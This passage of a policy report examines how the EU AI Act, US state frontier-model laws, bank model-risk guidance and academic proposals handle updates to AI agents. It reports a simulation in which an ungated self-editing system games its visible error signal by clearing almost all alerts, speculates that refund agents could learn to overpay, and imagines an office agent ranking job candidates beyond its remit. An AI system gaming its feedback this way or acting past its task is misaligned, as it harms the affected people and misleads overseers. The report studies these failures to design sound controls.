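A prompt can also bring a system under these rules for the first time. If a company writes a template that makes a general-purpose chat system filter CVs, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if nobody changes the weights. The purpose is less obvious when an agent chooses its own steps. A manager might ask a general office agent to "sort out" a vacancy, and the agent might start ranking candidates. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines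 on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, explains that a vendor can't rely on terms of service that exclude hiring if its marketing promotes that use.

A new assessment often involves no outside approval. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a hiring or credit system assesses it without an independent body. Authorities can investigate later, but the company that wants to release the change decides whether it complies.

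### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles a PCCP, except that no regulator has to authorise the plan for a hiring system.

It isn't clear whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory "continues to learn". An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fairly describes what saved notes do. But the passage also refers to changes in the algorithm, and a regulator might decide that saved notes don't change the algorithm.

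The vendor has a second option, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the vendor planned. It could document which facts agents may save, what those facts may influence and how much results may change before staff intervene. Such a plan would cover a note that an interview room has closed, but probably not a free-text note about which candidates do well, since nobody could say beforehand what that note would contain.

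Many small updates can add up to a substantial modification even if none is substantial alone. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could periodically check whether this has happened, much as comparing each version with a fixed reference prevents bio-creep. CERRE also warns that defining "substantial modification" too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. Its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, contributed to the publication series, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition.

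None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for hiring, credit and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products has until August 2028. A private company's system already in use by the date that applies to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

This gives companies a reason to keep an old design, even when an update would make it safer. But an agent's operator may not have that choice, because it must move to a new model if the provider retires the old weights. A regulator might treat that move as a significant change in design. Providers retire models regularly, so an exemption that depends on keeping the same model might not last long.

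The same regulation requires companies to share more information with each other. When someone else becomes the provider of a modified high-risk system, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule, which now names AI models explicitly, requires suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what help they will give. Companies that breach either duty can be fined.

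A staged release may fall outside the Act's exemption for research and testing, which covers work done before a system goes on the market but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that if the vendor tries an updated hiring agent on 1% of applicants, a regulator could treat the trial as either research on a new version or deployment of a modified system. The Act permits such tests under regulated conditions, including a registered plan and the consent of the people involved. A vendor that doesn't meet these conditions might need the full assessment before even the smallest stage of its release.

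### When a modified model gets a new provider

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model may become its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

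Few operators will come close. Suppose the original training took 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The retailer fine-tunes a version with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) on a million refund cases of 2,000 tokens each. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

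That is less than a thousandth of the threshold. Prompts, memory notes and retrieved documents don't modify the model at all, so they can't make the retailer its provider.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but requires developers to report safety incidents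 within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

Neither state approves models before release. The retailer's changes to prompts, notes and documents wouldn't trigger either law, because it doesn't develop frontier models. A frontier developer's prompt edits probably wouldn't trigger them, since the modifications named in California's law, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change a model's weights. Edits to Grok's prompt in 2025 changed its public answers within hours, but a similar edit today probably wouldn't require a new report.

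### A gap in US bank guidance

US banks have long had rules of good practice for the models they use to set prices, judge credit and detect crime. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks test models before use, monitor them and have independent experts challenge them. It also recommends assessing risks that affect several models at once because the models share data or assumptions, which is a central concern for a fleet.

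A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaces a statistical credit model with an agent, the guidance therefore no longer applies, even though the agent may be harder to predict. Changes to the agent's prompts, memory or retrieval would not trigger a review under the guidance.

The exclusion changes less than it seems to, because the guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers and regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must also apply their general risk controls to agents. In July, regulators were still planning to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

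### Software that approves pre-specified edits

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes change control for agents that process credit applications. The weights stay fixed, and software may propose edits only to instructions, the logic of tool calls and which checks to use from an approved library. A gate tests each edit and records the result before the edit goes live. Every record contains a checksum linked to the one before, so removing or reordering records breaks the chain.

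He tested the gate in a simulation with 23,000 alerts about companies whose owners' names matched entries in sources such as sanctions lists or negative news. At first, the system had to flag a company if the match was of a relevant kind and the owner held at least 25%. Then, depending on the run, the ownership threshold rose, some kinds of match stopped counting, or the calculation had to follow ownership through a chain of companies. After these changes, the old checks flagged too many cases.

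To pass the gate, an edit had to reduce the targeted kind of error by more than chance would explain. If it corrected *b* errors and introduced *c* among *n* relevant cases, its improvement was (*b* − *c*) / *n*, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this improvement had to be above zero. The edit also could not make more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions wrong.

One proposed edit would have made the system ignore official designations. It removed 287 false alarms and added 4 among 4,561 cases, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it would also have turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors, so the gate rejected it.

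The table shows the results for a moderate change, after which negative news no longer justified a flag by itself.

| Method | False alarms | Missed flags |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old checks | 36.9% | 1.8% |
| Accept edits that reduce visible errors | 2.0% | 79.7% |
| Use the gate with answers under the old rule | 36.9% | 1.8% |
| Use the gate with answers under the new rule | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Without the gate, the system learned to clear almost everyone. Analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of cleared cases, so most of the errors they found were false alarms, and the easiest way to reduce those was to stop flagging. Refund agents could similarly learn to overpay if they learn from complaints, because customers rarely complain about overpayments.

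Across 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none increased errors on past cases the gate hadn't used. The ungated version admitted 550, of which 309 were harmful. But in the hardest version of the ownership change, the gate repeatedly rejected the correct repair, and only 5 of 10 runs recovered. When the limit on spoiled decisions was raised from 0.5% to 1%, all 10 runs recovered.

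The study is good evidence that approving updates based on visible errors is dangerous, but weak evidence that the gate would work for real agents. Neither the simulated agent nor the software that proposed edits was a language model, and the library always contained the right repair. The cases used to check the gate's decisions also closely resembled those the gate had already used, so a perfect record was likely.

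In this design, a person must write down a new rule before the software can adapt to it. The gate that checked edits against answers under the old rule rejected all 8,490 of them, including the exactly correct one 470 times, because a correct repair looked like a mistake. Akhtyamov argues that a company could describe the permitted edits and the gate in its AI Act documentation, so that each edit the gate admits would count as planned. He acknowledges that the design offers no protection if the model provider changes the underlying weights.

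### What people can know about a change

An update can comply with every rule and still mislead users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which the same input produces a different output after an update and users can't tell why. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience outdated without their noticing.

The main example is software that helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. An update slightly improves its overall accuracy but changes its recommendations for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The software company can show that its update stayed within approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that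 the doctor had a fair chance to learn what had changed.

Announcing every update would bury such changes among trivial ones. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose measuring several aspects of the system's behaviour and disclosing an update when

Δ(**m**₀, **m**ₜ) > ε

where **m**₀ holds the measurements at deployment, **m**ₜ holds those after the update, Δ is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is a threshold. Suppose the refund agents used to approve 80% of damage claims, ask for a photograph in 60% and pass 5% to staff. After an update, the figures are 76%, 66% and 7%. Adding the differences gives 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 points. With a threshold of 10, the retailer would have to disclose the update.

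The choice of measurements matters as much as the threshold. If approvals fell by 20 points for expensive goods that make up 5% of claims, the overall rate would fall by only one point, and nobody would receive a notice. The retailer would need to measure such groups separately. It should also reset the baseline after each notice, or even later updates that changed nothing could each trigger another notice.

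Different people need different information. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short warning on the screen where they make the decision, and auditors would get the full record. A customer who is refused a refund sees neither version of the agent, so she can't compare them. The retailer could usefully tell her, along with the refusal, that it recently changed how it assesses such claims, and offer a review by a person.

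*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a similar duty for US government agencies, which have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. If an agency updates the system that assesses disability benefits and approvals fall sharply, it may in effect have changed the rule without announcing it. Under the proposal, an agency would have to give notice and explain the expected impact when an update materially affects outcomes, the factors behind decisions or particular groups of people. A change to the model's basic architecture could also trigger this duty. The agency would log smaller changes.

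Because most of these factors concern results, a prompt edit or a new set of documents could require notice as easily as new weights. Memory could too, if accumulated notes shifted approvals past a preset threshold. Caputo's proposal isn't law, and it would be difficult to separate updates that need only notice from those that need more. He describes the notice duty as lighter than the full process for new regulations, which includes public comment, but argues that updates that rewrite the rule in practice should go through the existing process for amending rules. Agencies would have a strong incentive to classify their updates as needing only notice.

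### Choosing between approval, notice and correction

| Method | Delay | Main cost | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Days to months | Reviewing every change, including harmless ones | People who keep getting the old version's mistakes |
| Notice | None, or a fixed notice period | Deciding which changes matter, and reading about them | Whoever receives a notice but can't act on it |
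| Correction afterwards | None | Monitoring, tracing and compensation | People harmed before someone finds the fault |

Government approval of each update would suit most agents poorly. If 10,000 operators each edited a prompt once a week and a review took 20 hours, regulators would need about 5,200 full-time reviewers. The delay could also do more harm than the faults. In the earlier example, an update would prevent 50 wrong refusals a day but might contain a severe fault. A 30-day review would avoid an average of 100 wrong payments but leave 1,500 customers wrongly refused.

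Correcting mistakes afterward works reasonably well for refunds, because the retailer can find them in its records and pay the people it refused, but it works badly for hiring. If an update wrongly rejected 200 applicants, they would get the same letter as every other rejected applicant and have little reason to complain. By the time an auditor found the fault, other people would have the jobs. Updates to agents that make such decisions therefore need advance approval from someone independent of the team that wants to release them, and the AI Act's internal assessments don't guarantee this.

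For most other updates, an outside reviewer can approve the agents' purpose, the limits on their tools and the tests each change must pass. The operator can then approve individual updates within those limits, because only the operator can test the finished combination. Agents may add facts to memory in an approved form, but a note that changes who gets paid needs a person's approval.

Notice is most valuable between companies, because an operator can act on it. A contract could require the model provider and the platform to announce changes that affect behaviour, describe known regressions and keep the old version available for, say, 30 days. That would give the retailer time to test the new version and decide whether to refuse it. Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the provider's standard ones. Legislators have a better case for requiring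 notice to all business customers than for approving each update themselves, since a provider can write one notice for all of them.
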